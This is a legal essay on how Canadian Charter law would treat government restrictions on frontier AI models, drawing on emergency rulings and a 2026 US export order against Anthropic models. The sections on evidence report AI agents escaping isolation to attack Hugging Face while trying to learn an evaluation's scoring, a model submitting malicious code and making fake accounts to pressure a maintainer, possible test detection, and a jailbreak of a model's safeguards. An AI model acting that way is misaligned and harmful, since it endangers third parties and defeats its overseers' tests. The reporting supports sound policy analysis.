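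A claim of this kind succeeds only if the government intended to interfere with expression or substantially interfered with it. Interference is substantial when the lack of a platform makes meaningful expression effectively impossible. The Court has also held that removing a platform people once had does not turn their demand for it into a complaint about interference.

These rules would defeat some AI claims. If a province offered residents a free chatbot and then closed it to save money, users who challenged the closure would be asking the province to keep supplying a service. They could still write, search the internet and use other chatbots, so they would struggle to show that meaningful expression had become impossible. A demand that Canada subsidise access to an expensive model, or persuade a foreign developer to serve Canadians, would face the same problem.

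A ban on a private company's model differs from the laws in *Baier* and *Toronto*, which concerned offices and elections that legislation had created. People can offer and use a chatbot without any statute. The company built the model, the customer is willing to pay for it, and both ask only that the government not interfere. Their claim is closer to a complaint that the government is restricting expression than to a demand that it provide a means of expression, although defining the right as "access to frontier AI" makes it sound like such a demand.

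A licensing law should be treated as a restriction rather than a statutory benefit if people would be free to carry on the activity without it. Developers would be free to release their models without a licensing law. A government might answer that once it has set up a licensing system, permission to release a model is a benefit created by statute. By that reasoning, it could also require a licence for every novel and describe the licence as a platform that it had no duty to provide.

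The availability of other chatbots is also a weaker defence of a ban than of a refusal to provide a public service. A ban on one novel would limit section 2(b) even if readers could still buy every other novel. Substitutes would matter later, when a court weighed the harm of the ban, because they affect how much the public loses. The loss may be small if the banned model is only slightly better than one that remains available, but some users will lose a great deal if it is the only system that can help with a rare disease or an obscure legal problem.

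Section 2(b) contains no general right to information, and it gives people access to government records only when secrecy would substantially impede meaningful public discussion. A government might cite cases applying this rule against users who say they need a model to learn things. But the people in those cases wanted the state to hand over its own records, while a chatbot's user wants the state to stop blocking a private source.

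### Why section 7 adds little

Section 7 of the Charter protects life, liberty and security of the person, but *Irwin Toy* held that only human beings enjoy these rights. A corporate developer can raise section 7 when defending itself against a prosecution, but it ordinarily cannot use the section to challenge a regulation that costs it revenue.

Human owners have little more success with commercial claims. In *Siemens v Manitoba* (2003), business owners challenged a law that let their town vote to remove video lottery machines. The Supreme Court held that section 7 does not protect the ability to earn business revenue by one's chosen means. The same rule would apply to a programmer who loses income because a model is unavailable.

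An individual who faced imprisonment for using or sharing a model would have a better section 7 claim, because prison affects liberty. A patient might too, if she could prove that losing a particular system seriously endangered her health. Even then, she would have to show that the government had deprived her of the right in a way that violated the principles of fundamental justice, for example through an arbitrary rule or one far broader than its purpose.

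## Emergency and pandemic rulings: proving a danger that is uncertain

If a restriction on a frontier model limits expression, the government will often have to justify it before the feared harm has occurred. Two appeal rulings from early 2026 show how Canadian courts handle uncertain dangers. In January the Federal Court of Appeal held that the federal government had failed to justify emergency measures it used against protesters in 2022. Four weeks later the Supreme Court of Canada held that Newfoundland and Labrador had justified barring entry to most non-residents early in the COVID-19 pandemic.

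### Reasoned apprehension of harm

A government does not have to prove that a harm will happen. In *Sharpe*, the child pornography case, the Supreme Court rejected the argument that Parliament needed scientific proof that possessing such material harms children. A "reasoned apprehension of harm" was enough, a fear based on reasons that a court can examine. The judges then examined the evidence, which was disputed on whether the material makes abuse seem normal to its owners and whether it incites them to offend. The evidence was much stronger that abusers use the material to groom victims and that demand for it leads to more abuse in its production.

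*Harper v Canada* (2004) applied the same idea to elections. Stephen Harper challenged a federal limit on election advertising spending by people and groups other than parties and candidates. Parliament feared that rich advertisers would drown out everyone else. Nobody could measure that effect precisely, but the majority held that courts may rely on a reasoned apprehension of harm when the social science is inconclusive or conflicting. Three judges disagreed with the result because they saw no evidence that wealthy advertisers would dominate the debate and considered the danger hypothetical.

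These cases seem to require less than *RJR-MacDonald*, which required the government to rely on a "rational inference from evidence or established truths". But the Supreme Court also said in *Sharpe* that bare assertions are not enough, and the Federal Court of Appeal cited the two cases together in its 2026 ruling. Read together, they allow a government to be unsure how likely or how large a harm is, provided that it has some evidence of how the harm could come about. They do not specify how much evidence is needed, so judges can agree on the rule and still disagree about the result.

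A government defending an AI restriction would quote *Harper*, but a judge may be less willing to accept theory alone. Researchers can test a model hundreds of times, with and without its safeguards, whereas nobody can rerun an election without the advertisements.

### The Emergencies Act and the convoy protests

In late January 2022, protesters drove hundreds of vehicles, many of them large trucks, into Ottawa to oppose COVID-19 rules, including a new vaccination requirement for truckers crossing the border. They blocked streets around Parliament for about three weeks. Other protesters blocked border crossings, including the bridge between Windsor and Detroit. On 14 February the federal cabinet declared a public order emergency under the Emergencies Act, which no government had used since Parliament passed it in 1988.

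The cabinet then issued regulations and a separate economic order. The regulations prohibited taking part in a public assembly that could reasonably be expected to breach the peace, for instance by seriously disrupting traffic or trade. They also prohibited travelling to such an assembly or giving property to those involved. Violations carried a maximum penalty of five years in prison. The economic order required banks to freeze the accounts of people who broke the regulations and to give information about them to the RCMP or the Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS). The government revoked the emergency after nine days.

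The court challenge became known as *Canadian Frontline Nurses v Canada*, although the group of that name had no standing to sue. Two advocacy organisations, the Canadian Civil Liberties Association and the Canadian Constitution Foundation, argued much of the case. Justice Richard Mosley of the Federal Court ruled against the government in January 2024. Three judges of the Federal Court of Appeal unanimously upheld his ruling in *Attorney General of Canada v. Canadian Civil Liberties Association* (2026). Judges have seldom been so strict about emergencies. *Not Such an Emergency* (2026), a post on the legal blog Administrative Law Matters, describes "reflexive deference" as the norm in common law courts.

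The government lost first on statutory grounds. The Act lets cabinet declare this kind of emergency only if it has reasonable grounds to believe there is a threat to Canada's security, which in this case meant the threat or use of serious violence for political ends. The strongest evidence came from a blockade at Coutts, Alberta, where police seized 14 firearms on the morning of the declaration and charged four people with conspiracy to commit murder. Beyond Coutts, the judges found mostly economic damage, vague reports and speculation about what the protests might lead to.

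CSIS had concluded that the protests did not meet the legal definition of a security threat. Its view did not bind cabinet, but the judges thought it deserved substantial weight. The head of the federal civil service asked for another threat assessment on 14 February, and cabinet went ahead before anyone had prepared it. The memorandum advising the prime minister to use the Act conceded that its legal conclusion "may be vulnerable to challenge".

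Government lawyers argued that cabinet did not have to wait for violence. The court accepted that this might be a valid consideration in deciding whether to use the power, but said that cabinet first needed compelling and credible information that a threat existed. A minister could face the same difficulty under an AI statute that allowed restrictions only on reasonable grounds to believe that a model threatened national security, and could lose without the court considering the Charter. Parliament could avoid this by writing a looser threshold, but the challenge would then be about whether the statute itself was justified.

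The judges then applied the Oakes test to the regulations. They treated even the blockades as expression, drawing on the parking example in *Irwin Toy*, but they were mainly concerned about people who had blocked nothing. Someone who stood quietly on Parliament Hill with a placard, or anyone who brought them food or water, could go to prison because others at the protest had parked trucks in the road.

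Clearing the blockades was a pressing and substantial objective, and the two advocacy groups accepted that the regulations were rationally connected to it. The regulations failed at minimal impairment because Cabinet had less restrictive options. It could have confined them to Ontario and Alberta, where the protests were most active, and extended them later if necessary. It could also have prohibited the blockades without prohibiting attendance at the protest, as Nova Scotia and Ontario had already done in their emergency rules. On the final balancing, the court said only, in half a sentence, that the government had not shown that the benefits outweighed the harm.

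The economic order produced a more mixed result. Section 8 of the Charter protects people against unreasonable search and seizure, and the court held that freezing an account did not engage it because the freeze affected property, not privacy. But requiring banks to hand over customers' financial information without a warrant did violate section 8. The banks had little idea how to identify the people covered by the order, and the RCMP told them to "leverage the news". The disclosure requirement also failed at minimal impairment. The government could have barred police from using the information in prosecutions, or made them get a court's permission first.

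### The government's complaint about hindsight

The Attorney General of Canada's *Applicant's Memorandum of Argument* (2026), which asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, argues that the lower courts judged a fast-moving crisis with hindsight. It says that on 14 February nobody could predict where the next blockade would appear, and that police could not walk through a crowd separating the truck drivers from their passengers, or the people blocking the road from those bringing them water. The government also says the courts described its aim too narrowly. It says it wanted to end the blockades peacefully and permanently, which included preventing new ones. A ban on whole gatherings is easier to defend if that was the aim.

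The Federal Court of Appeal had already dealt with part of this complaint. It agreed that cabinet could not have known whether the trouble at Coutts was over. But the Emergencies Act expressly allows an emergency to cover only part of Canada, so cabinet did not need hindsight to see that option. This reasoning is convincing about where the emergency applied, but less so about the crowd in Ottawa, where separating peaceful protesters from the others may have been difficult in practice, whatever the regulations said.

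Informed people have disagreed about the episode. The public inquiry that the Act requires after an emergency concluded in 2023 that the government had met the legal standard (Bronskill, 2026, *Supreme Court of Canada to hear federal appeal*). On 22 October 2026, the Supreme Court agreed to hear the government's appeal, along with cross-appeals by the two advocacy groups. Deadlines for written arguments run to May 2027, and the Court has not set a hearing date (Supreme Court of Canada, 2026, docket for *Attorney General of Canada, et al. v. Canadian Civil Liberties Association*). Until the Court rules, a challenger to an AI restriction can rely on the appeal court's reasoning, but not with great confidence.

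### Kimberley Taylor and the Newfoundland travel ban

Newfoundland and Labrador declared a public health emergency on 18 March 2020. On 29 April its chief medical officer authorised a ban on non-residents entering the province, with limited exceptions, according to York University's *Travel Bans in Taylor v Newfoundland and Labrador* (2026). Kimberley Taylor, who lived in Nova Scotia, asked for an exemption to attend her mother's burial. Officials refused on 8 May but reversed the decision eight days later, as CFJC Today's *Newfoundland’s COVID-19 travel restriction a justifiable Charter infringement* (2026) reports. Taylor still went to court, arguing that the ban violated section 6 of the Charter, which protects the right to enter Canada and move within it.

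At trial in 2020, Justice Donald Burrage heard medical evidence and epidemiological modelling of how the virus might spread with and without the ban. The obvious milder alternative was to admit visitors but make them isolate for 14 days. Burrage thought this would protect the province less, because some people would not comply. He also reasoned that an emergency leaves less time to gather evidence, and that officials trying to prevent deaths may act on a precautionary basis. He found that the ban limited Taylor's rights but was justified.

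The province had lifted the ban by the time the case reached the provincial Court of Appeal, which declined to decide it because the dispute no longer had any practical effect. The Supreme Court decided the case anyway on 13 February 2026, in its first ruling on a constitutional challenge to a COVID-19 emergency measure. It held that the ban limited two guarantees in section 6, but that the limit was justified under section 1 (Supreme Court of Canada, 2026). Four of the nine judges dissented in part.

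The ban therefore passed every step of the Oakes test. It aimed to protect people from a deadly disease, and keeping travellers out was a reasonable way to slow the virus's arrival. On minimal impairment, the federal government's memorandum cites *Taylor* for the point that courts should not demand perfection or judge with hindsight. In the final balancing, the majority held that the benefits to public health "outweighed the temporary limits on free movement" (quoted in Mach, 2026, *SCC says Newfoundland and Labrador COVID-19 travel ban breached rights*).

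Law360 Canada (2026) lists scientific uncertainty among the Court's reasons for upholding the ban, together with rising case numbers and loss of life. A government restricting a frontier model would want to rely on uncertainty too, but the uncertainty in Newfoundland was limited. Scientists did not know exactly how the virus would spread or how many people it would kill, but they knew that it existed, that it was deadly and that travellers carried it. In the convoy case, the government was unsure whether serious violence would happen at all, and its intelligence agency did not think the legal threshold had been met.

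The cases also differed in what the government could have done instead. Two provinces had already written narrower rules against blockades, whereas the milder alternative in Newfoundland depended on every visitor obeying it. Another difference is that the convoy regulations restricted political protest, which courts protect more strongly than almost any other expression.

A restriction on AI could resemble either case. If tests showed that a model gave effective help with attacks on hospital computers, and the only dispute was how many users would misuse it, the government could rely on *Taylor*. If officials said only that models were improving quickly and that something terrible might follow, their argument would be more like the cabinet's in 2022. Duration would also matter, since the emergency measures lasted days and the travel ban was temporary, while a model could remain off the market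 for years.

### Who bears the risk of a factual mistake

Twenty years before either ruling, the Canadian constitutional scholar Sujit Choudhry argued in *So What Is the Real Legacy of Oakes?* (2006) that the demand for cogent evidence in *Oakes* fits poorly with how governments make policy, because officials extrapolate from partial data, borrow from other countries and sometimes guess. Better evidence may not exist until someone has tried the policy, and a court that insists on proof may prevent anyone from trying it.

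Choudhry sees arguments about deference as largely about who should bear the risk of error. If judges require firm proof, the people the law was meant to protect may suffer a harm that the government predicted correctly but could not yet demonstrate. If judges accept a plausible prediction, the people whose rights the law limits may lose something valuable because of a danger that was never real. A rule about evidence can shift the risk from one group to the other but cannot remove it.

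This explains why the majority and the dissent in *Harper* could look at the same thin evidence and reach opposite conclusions. It does not say who should bear the risk in a given case. One sensible consideration is which mistake is easier to correct. A government can lift a temporary restriction once tests come back clean, although customers will have lost some months of use. It cannot reverse a death. Another is who could have reduced the uncertainty. A government that had the power to test a model and chose not to has a weaker claim to the benefit of the doubt. (Choudhry is not a neutral observer of the current litigation, since he is counsel for the Canadian Constitution Foundation in the Emergencies Act appeal.)

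Courts usually use the minimal impairment step to decide who bears the risk. *R. v. Oakes 1986–1997* (Trakman, Cole-Hamilton and Gatien, 1998) reviewed the Supreme Court's early section 1 decisions and found that governments lost most often at that step. *Proportionality and Judicial Activism* (Petersen, 2017) compared courts in Canada, Germany and South Africa and found that Canadian judges relied mainly on the existence of less restrictive measures, while German judges more often struck laws down in the final balancing.

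Such counts need some care because they record only the step that judges gave as their reason, and a law that fails at minimal impairment may have had other faults. The convoy ruling, for example, would count as a failure at minimal impairment, although the judges also rejected the regulations in the final balancing without much discussion. Still, the pattern suggests that a government should put its effort into gathering evidence about what milder restrictions could achieve. It would need that evidence to pass minimal impairment, while evidence that a model is dangerous would probably be enough for the early steps.

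### What a government could file about frontier models

By late 2026, a government's lawyers would have more than thought experiments to rely on. They could ask an expert witness to explain two published investigations of attacks on real targets by AI agents, meaning models that carry out tasks by themselves.

In July 2026, agents built by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR (August 2026), an independent evaluator, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had communicated through an unsanctioned message board. About 700 joined the attack. Their main motive seems to have been to learn how the evaluation was scored.

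The report is strong evidence that frontier models can break into a real organisation's systems, and that a leading developer can fail to contain them. A court could no longer dismiss the danger as science fiction. The report is less direct evidence for restricting public access. The attack began in a developer's own evaluation, not in a customer's account, so a ban on selling the model to the public would not have prevented it, though stricter isolation of test systems might have. The government could reasonably reply that a criminal with access to similar agents might direct them at a target deliberately, but METR was not investigating what members of the public can do with a released product and its safeguards.

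In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project during a cyber test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The model also created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) reports that no harm resulted. When researchers replayed the scenario, telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not reduce the rate of attacks.

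That finding would help a government answer the suggestion that the model had merely thought it was playing a game. But the institute ran the test with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off, and a court considering a ban would want to know what the model does with the safeguards on. Requiring them would be an obvious alternative to a ban if they reliably stop such attacks, but the government's case becomes much stronger if users can easily get around them.

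The institute also found that newer Claude models attacked less often. A developer would argue that this proves the problem can be fixed without restricting public access. But the newer models' outputs also described the situation as a test more often, so some of the improvement could be due to the models detecting the test, and they might behave differently elsewhere. A judge would probably need expert evidence to decide how much weight to give each explanation.

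Neither report measures how much public access to a model adds to the danger. To measure this, a government would want to compare what attackers of ordinary skill can do with the restricted model to what they can do without it, including with any open-weight model they could download instead. It would also want records of attempted misuse by real customers and tests of narrower measures, such as limiting access to approved users. Much of this information belongs to the developers, so a government that wanted to rely on it should have a legal power to demand it and use that power before imposing the restriction.

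### How far precaution can go

Waiting for better evidence can allow the harm to occur. For example, the first conclusive proof that a model could help someone start an epidemic might be an actual epidemic. The federal government similarly says in its memorandum that officials should be able to respond to a crisis without waiting for further, possibly violent, consequences. The case for early action is strongest where the harm would be severe and irreversible. Courts accepted similar reasoning in *Taylor*, where wrongly keeping the border open could have led to deaths.

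The objection is that anyone can imagine a catastrophe, and if the imagined harm is large enough, even a tiny chance of it seems to outweigh any ordinary loss. No restriction could then fail the final balancing. A government could use that reasoning to ban chemistry textbooks, or to keep a restriction forever, since no number of safe years would prove that the next one will be safe. The Federal Court of Appeal was worried about this kind of argument in the convoy case, where it criticised the government's explanation for relying on what "could" happen.

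Precaution can also count against a restriction. If the government withdraws a model that hospitals use to repair their software, and attackers switch to another one, patients may be less safe. A court that considered only the dangers of access would overlook this risk.

The more persuasive position is that the severity of a harm should lower the probability the government must prove, but should not excuse it from explaining how the harm would happen. Officials should be able to identify the capability that worries them, point to evidence that the model or a closely related one has it, and explain why milder measures would not be enough. They should also set a date to review the evidence. Canadian courts have not adopted this as a formula, but it is consistent with *Sharpe*, where the judges examined each alleged route to harm, and with the different results in *Taylor* and the convoy case.

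### Evidence the challenger cannot see

Some of the best evidence about a dangerous model may be secret. An intelligence agency may know that a hostile state is using the model, or a classified test report may describe an attack that still works. The government then has to choose between revealing information it wants to protect and defending the restriction without that evidence.

Canadian law protects such material in several ways. Under section 39 of the Canada Evidence Act, the government can certify that a document contains cabinet secrets, and judges then cannot look at it. Under a different part of the Act, which covers national security information, a Federal Court judge weighs the public interest in disclosure against the injury it would cause, and can order the release of a summary instead of the document.

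Secrecy of this kind can hurt the government's case. In *RJR-MacDonald*, the federal government refused to disclose its study of alternatives to a total ban on tobacco advertising. Justice McLachlin found it hard not to infer that the study undermined the government's position. A court could draw the same inference if a government banned a model and withheld its analysis of filters or licensing.

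In the convoy litigation, the government at first withheld the submissions to cabinet and later produced redacted cabinet minutes. The memorandum to the prime minister was also heavily redacted, and the judges remarked that it discussed no specific risk of serious violence. They knew about the CSIS assessment largely through the public inquiry, which had questioned the agency's director in private and released a summary. The Emergencies Act requires such an inquiry, but an ordinary AI statute probably would not, so a challenger might never learn that an agency had disagreed with the minister.

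Courts sometimes let a government rely on evidence the other side cannot see, but they want safeguards. In *Charkaoui v Canada* (2007), the Supreme Court struck down a procedure for detaining and deporting non-citizens using secret evidence. Protecting national security was important enough to justify limiting rights, but the law failed at minimal impairment because Parliament could have let security-cleared lawyers test the evidence on the detainee's behalf. That case involved a person's liberty under section 7, so an AI company could not assume it would receive the same protection.

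Parliament adopted a related procedure for other disputes in 2024. When the Federal Courts review a federal official's decision, a judge may now consider sensitive information that the challenger never sees, and may appoint a special counsel to protect the challenger's interests. A developer contesting an order against its model could face such a hearing. The special counsel could question the government's experts, but might struggle to question them well without asking the developer's engineers how the model works, and secrecy rules would restrict those conversations.

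The government can avoid some of this by disclosing its findings without the dangerous details. METR and the UK AI Security Institute described what the agents did, and under what conditions, without publishing instructions for repeating the attacks. A Canadian agency could do the same with its own tests and give the judge the remaining details in private.

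## The June 2026 US order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to stop foreigners from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Within hours nobody could use them, in Canada or elsewhere. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, describes this as the first known American use of export controls to regulate a particular frontier model. Export controls require government permission to send goods, software or technology abroad or, in the American system, to release some of them to foreigners within the United States. Canadians lost a service that section 2(b) may well protect, but they had no Charter claim because no Canadian government had taken it away.

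### The letter and the shutdown

Anthropic had released both models on 9 June, built on the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong protections against misuse and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer protections and was available only to selected partners in Project Glasswing, the company's defensive cybersecurity programme. According to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a person close to the company said that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it.

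Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards (a jailbreak). They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives two conflicting accounts of what followed. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the government asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls only when the company refused. Anthropic said the vulnerabilities were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too. Some observers suspected retaliation, because the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic earlier in the year after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

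The letter, from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday. Lutnick required the company to obtain a licence before exporting either model to any destination or making it available to any foreign national. He said officials feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company did not comply. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) objected that the letter gave no specific details of the danger.

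"Foreign national" meant anyone who was neither an American citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. The order therefore covered a Canadian in Toronto and a Canadian working in Seattle on a temporary visa. It also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Rozenshtein pointed out that these might include some of the researchers needed to fix the safeguards.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

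### What changed before 30 June

More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the controls. On 26 June, Lutnick partly lifted them. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes a second letter in which he exempted the organisations on an approved list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5 remained under the controls.

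Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company says the classifier stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time but also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, faster warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research.

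The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide from 1 July. Mythos 5 initially returned only to a set of American organisations. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, a federal agency, had gained access to Mythos through Glasswing about a week before the order. On 2 July, Riehl (2026) was still asking whether any Canadian organisation had regained access to Mythos, in *Canadians can once again access Anthropic’s Fable after US lifts ban*.

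Anthropic also reported that, in its own tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5 had in Amazon's report, and every model it tested could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. Hoefer (2026) explains in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that these results leave little reason for the order if a government should restrict a model only for what it adds to an attacker's existing tools, but are irrelevant if a dangerous capability is enough by itself to justify a restriction. The second standard has some merit because a government cannot take back a capability once it has spread, but it would justify restricting nearly every frontier model, and the Commerce Department had restricted only Anthropic's.

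The tests are also better evidence about Fable 5 than about Mythos 5. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, and defended it mainly by pointing to the small number of partners who could use it.

### "Is informed" letters and deemed exports

Lutnick used what American export lawyers call an "is informed" letter. With such a letter, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control office, can tell one company in confidence that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement takes effect at once, without the public notice and comment that normally precede a new regulation. The bureau has used these letters mostly for computer chips. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) says they usually concern specific customers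 and calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented.

The main regulation Lutnick cited allows the Bureau of Industry and Security to send such a letter when there is "an unacceptable risk" that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Iran. The bureau then reviews any licence application with a presumption of refusal. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds it odd that an order based on this rule covered foreigners from every country. The government could answer that a rule limited to Russia would be easy to evade, because a Russian officer might open an account under a false name in Ottawa, but that officer could also evade the actual order by pretending to be an American.

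Lutnick also relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. An expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. In a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four members of Congress, two from each party, asked whether the department had followed the Act's notice process, what evidence supported the order, and what Anthropic would have to do to end it.

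The order could apply to foreigners inside the United States only through the "deemed export" rule. If an engineer in Boston shows controlled source code to a Canadian colleague on a temporary visa, the law treats this as an export to Canada. The definition in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016) covers releases of technology and source code, but not of object code, the form of a program that a computer runs.

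### Does answering a prompt export anything?

When someone in Canada uses Fable 5, their prompt goes to Anthropic's servers and an answer comes back, but the model's weights stay on the servers. Whether Anthropic has exported anything depends on what the government is trying to control, which Rozenshtein says could be the weights, the dangerous answers, or any access to the running model.

The weights fit export law best because they are the technology itself, but ordinary users never receive them. An answer might count as controlled technology if it contained information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, such as software for cyberattacks. That could justify a rule against certain answers, but Lutnick's letter was about the models as a whole. The order therefore seems to depend on the third possibility, that access alone is an export.

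The bureau's past statements make that difficult to argue. DeButts (2014) describes an official opinion that letting customers use controlled software on a server does not export it to them. Under *15 C.F.R. § 734.15* (2016), technology or software is released when a foreign person's inspection of an item reveals technology or source code, or when someone exchanges either with a foreign person. A Fable 5 user sees neither the weights nor the source code.

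Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access* (2026) reports that the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 for a bill that would let the bureau control remote access. Opponents of the order could argue that the House would not have needed the bill if existing law already covered remote access. The bill is only modest evidence of a gap in the law, because legislators sometimes pass bills to remove doubt about what existing law covers.

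The government's best reply is that a rival could use distillation, which means sending a model huge numbers of prompts and training another model on the answers. This transfers some of the model's abilities without copying its weights. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. Harvard Law Review answers that people can also work backwards from object code to source code, though with difficulty, and the deemed export rule still excludes object code. Because distillation takes so many prompts, it also seems a better reason to control bulk users than to cut off someone who asks ten questions a day.

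Anthropic might also have argued that Fable 5 was exempt under the exception for published software described in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*. Harvard Law Review calls this argument plausible because the model was widely available. But subscribers could use Fable 5 without being able to obtain a copy of it, which is not what people usually mean by publishing software.

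The order looks weaker as a control on access than it would as a control on model weights. Rozenshtein called the legal framework plausible on its face, but he wrote that the day before Bloomberg published the letter.

### Legion LegalTech's lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, based in San Jose, California, makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers and depends on Anthropic's models. Its development team includes Canadian nationals who work from Canada. They would still have been cut off from the models even if Anthropic had found a way to keep serving Americans.

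On 23 June, Legion sued the federal government in Washington, DC. *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company called the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential". Legion asked the court to set the order aside and signalled that it would seek an injunction against enforcement.

Legion mainly argued that the order exceeded the export statute, partly because using a model through the cloud does not release the model's technology. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion also relied on its "contractual right and license" to use Fable 5. A contract with Anthropic could not by itself stop the government from regulating the model, but it helped show that Legion had lost something definite.

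Legion also argued that the model and its answers were "informational materials", which a US statute on economic sanctions protects from certain controls. The protection reflects First Amendment values and would fit a chatbot's answers fairly well. However, Lutnick had relied on the export statute, which contains no such limit, so this argument was harder to win.

The court never ruled on any of this. Legion dropped the suit after access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from its law firm, Spencer Fane. Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case had been about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI infrastructure "without warning, without evidence, and without process". If the Commerce Department sends another such letter, the recipient will have no judgment from this case to rely on.

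### Mark Carney's response and section 32

Commenting on the shutdown during a visit to Ireland on 14 June, Prime Minister Mark Carney blamed "overreliance on certain models" (Gillies, 2026, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney says US AI restrictions underscore risks*). He said that nobody had done anything wrong, but that it would be wrong not to learn from the episode and "build out and diversify".

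This comment was about industrial policy, and Canadian constitutional law would have been little more use against the order. Under section 32, the Charter applies to Canada's own legislatures and governments, not to the US Commerce Department. This is true even though the users were in Canada, because the Charter does not bind everyone whose decisions affect Canadians. Canada's State Immunity Act would also normally prevent a Canadian court from hearing a case against the US government over a regulatory order.

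Canadian users who sued their own government for failing to get the models back would probably lose, because section 2(b) seldom requires a government to provide a means of expression and courts are reluctant to direct foreign policy. In *Canada v Khadr* (2010), the Supreme Court held that Canadian officials had violated the rights of Omar Khadr, a Canadian imprisoned at Guantanamo Bay, by questioning him there. It still refused to order the government to ask the United States to send him home. A court would be very unlikely to order a similar request for people who had only lost access to an AI model.

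The position would change if Canadian officials helped cause the loss of access. *Suresh v Canada* (2002), a deportation case, held that Canada can be responsible under section 7 for harm that others inflict abroad if its participation is closely enough connected to that harm. By analogy, if the Canadian government gave the US government the names of Canadians to block, those people could challenge that decision. There is no sign of any such involvement in June 2026.

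Carney's diversification policy could have a legal effect as well as an economic one. Canadians who relied on a model built and hosted in Canada would depend more on governments that the Charter binds. Switching to a French model would not have this advantage. Even a Canadian model might still be subject to some American export rules, which cover some foreign-made software that contains more than a set share of controlled American software.

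### Canadian officials abroad and foreigners outside Canada

The Charter's reach is also limited when Canadian officials act in another country. In *R v Hape* (2007), RCMP officers investigating money laundering worked with local police to search a Canadian businessman's offices in the Turks and Caicos Islands. The Supreme Court majority held that the Charter's protection against unreasonable searches did not apply to the officers' actions there, because Canada cannot enforce its law in another country without that country's consent.

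Under the exceptions in *Hape*, the Charter can apply if the other country consents, or if Canadian officials take part in a process that violates Canada's international human rights obligations. Khadr's case came under the second exception. A judge in Canada can also exclude evidence gathered abroad if using it would make a trial unfair.

In *R v McGregor* (2023), Canadian military police had used a local magistrate's warrant to search the Virginia home of a soldier posted to the United States. The Supreme Court majority declined to reconsider *Hape* because the search would have met the Charter's standards anyway.

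These cases would matter if, for example, Canadian investigators copied a developer's records at a data centre in Virginia. The developer would then have to rely mainly on American law. They would matter much less if a minister in Ottawa ordered a company to stop serving people in Canada. The minister would be acting within Canada even if the company and its servers were in California, so *Hape* should not prevent a Charter challenge to a Canadian version of Lutnick's order.

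Foreigners can rely on many Charter rights while they are in Canada. *Singh v Canada* (1985), a case about refugee claimants, held that "everyone" in section 7 includes every person physically present in the country. Foreigners outside Canada usually have no such protection. In *Slahi v Canada* (2009), the federal courts rejected Charter claims by two non-citizens at Guantanamo Bay whom Canadian officials had interviewed.

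If Canada barred foreigners from using a Canadian model, a student in Nairobi would therefore probably have no Charter claim. The model's Canadian developer could still sue, arguing that a rule about whom the model may answer limits the developer's own expression.

A foreign developer's case would depend on its connection to Canada. Clearview's freedom of expression claim succeeded, but the company had done business in Alberta. A developer with Canadian customers could make the same argument, while one that had never tried to offer its model in Canada would have a weaker case.

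### When a company restricts access itself

Before the government intervened, Anthropic had already limited Mythos to chosen organisations. ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) attributes this to the company's fears about cybersecurity. A Canadian hospital that asked for Mythos and received a refusal would have no Charter claim, because Anthropic is a private company and chose the restriction itself. (The model would have no claim either, since an AI system holds no Charter rights.)

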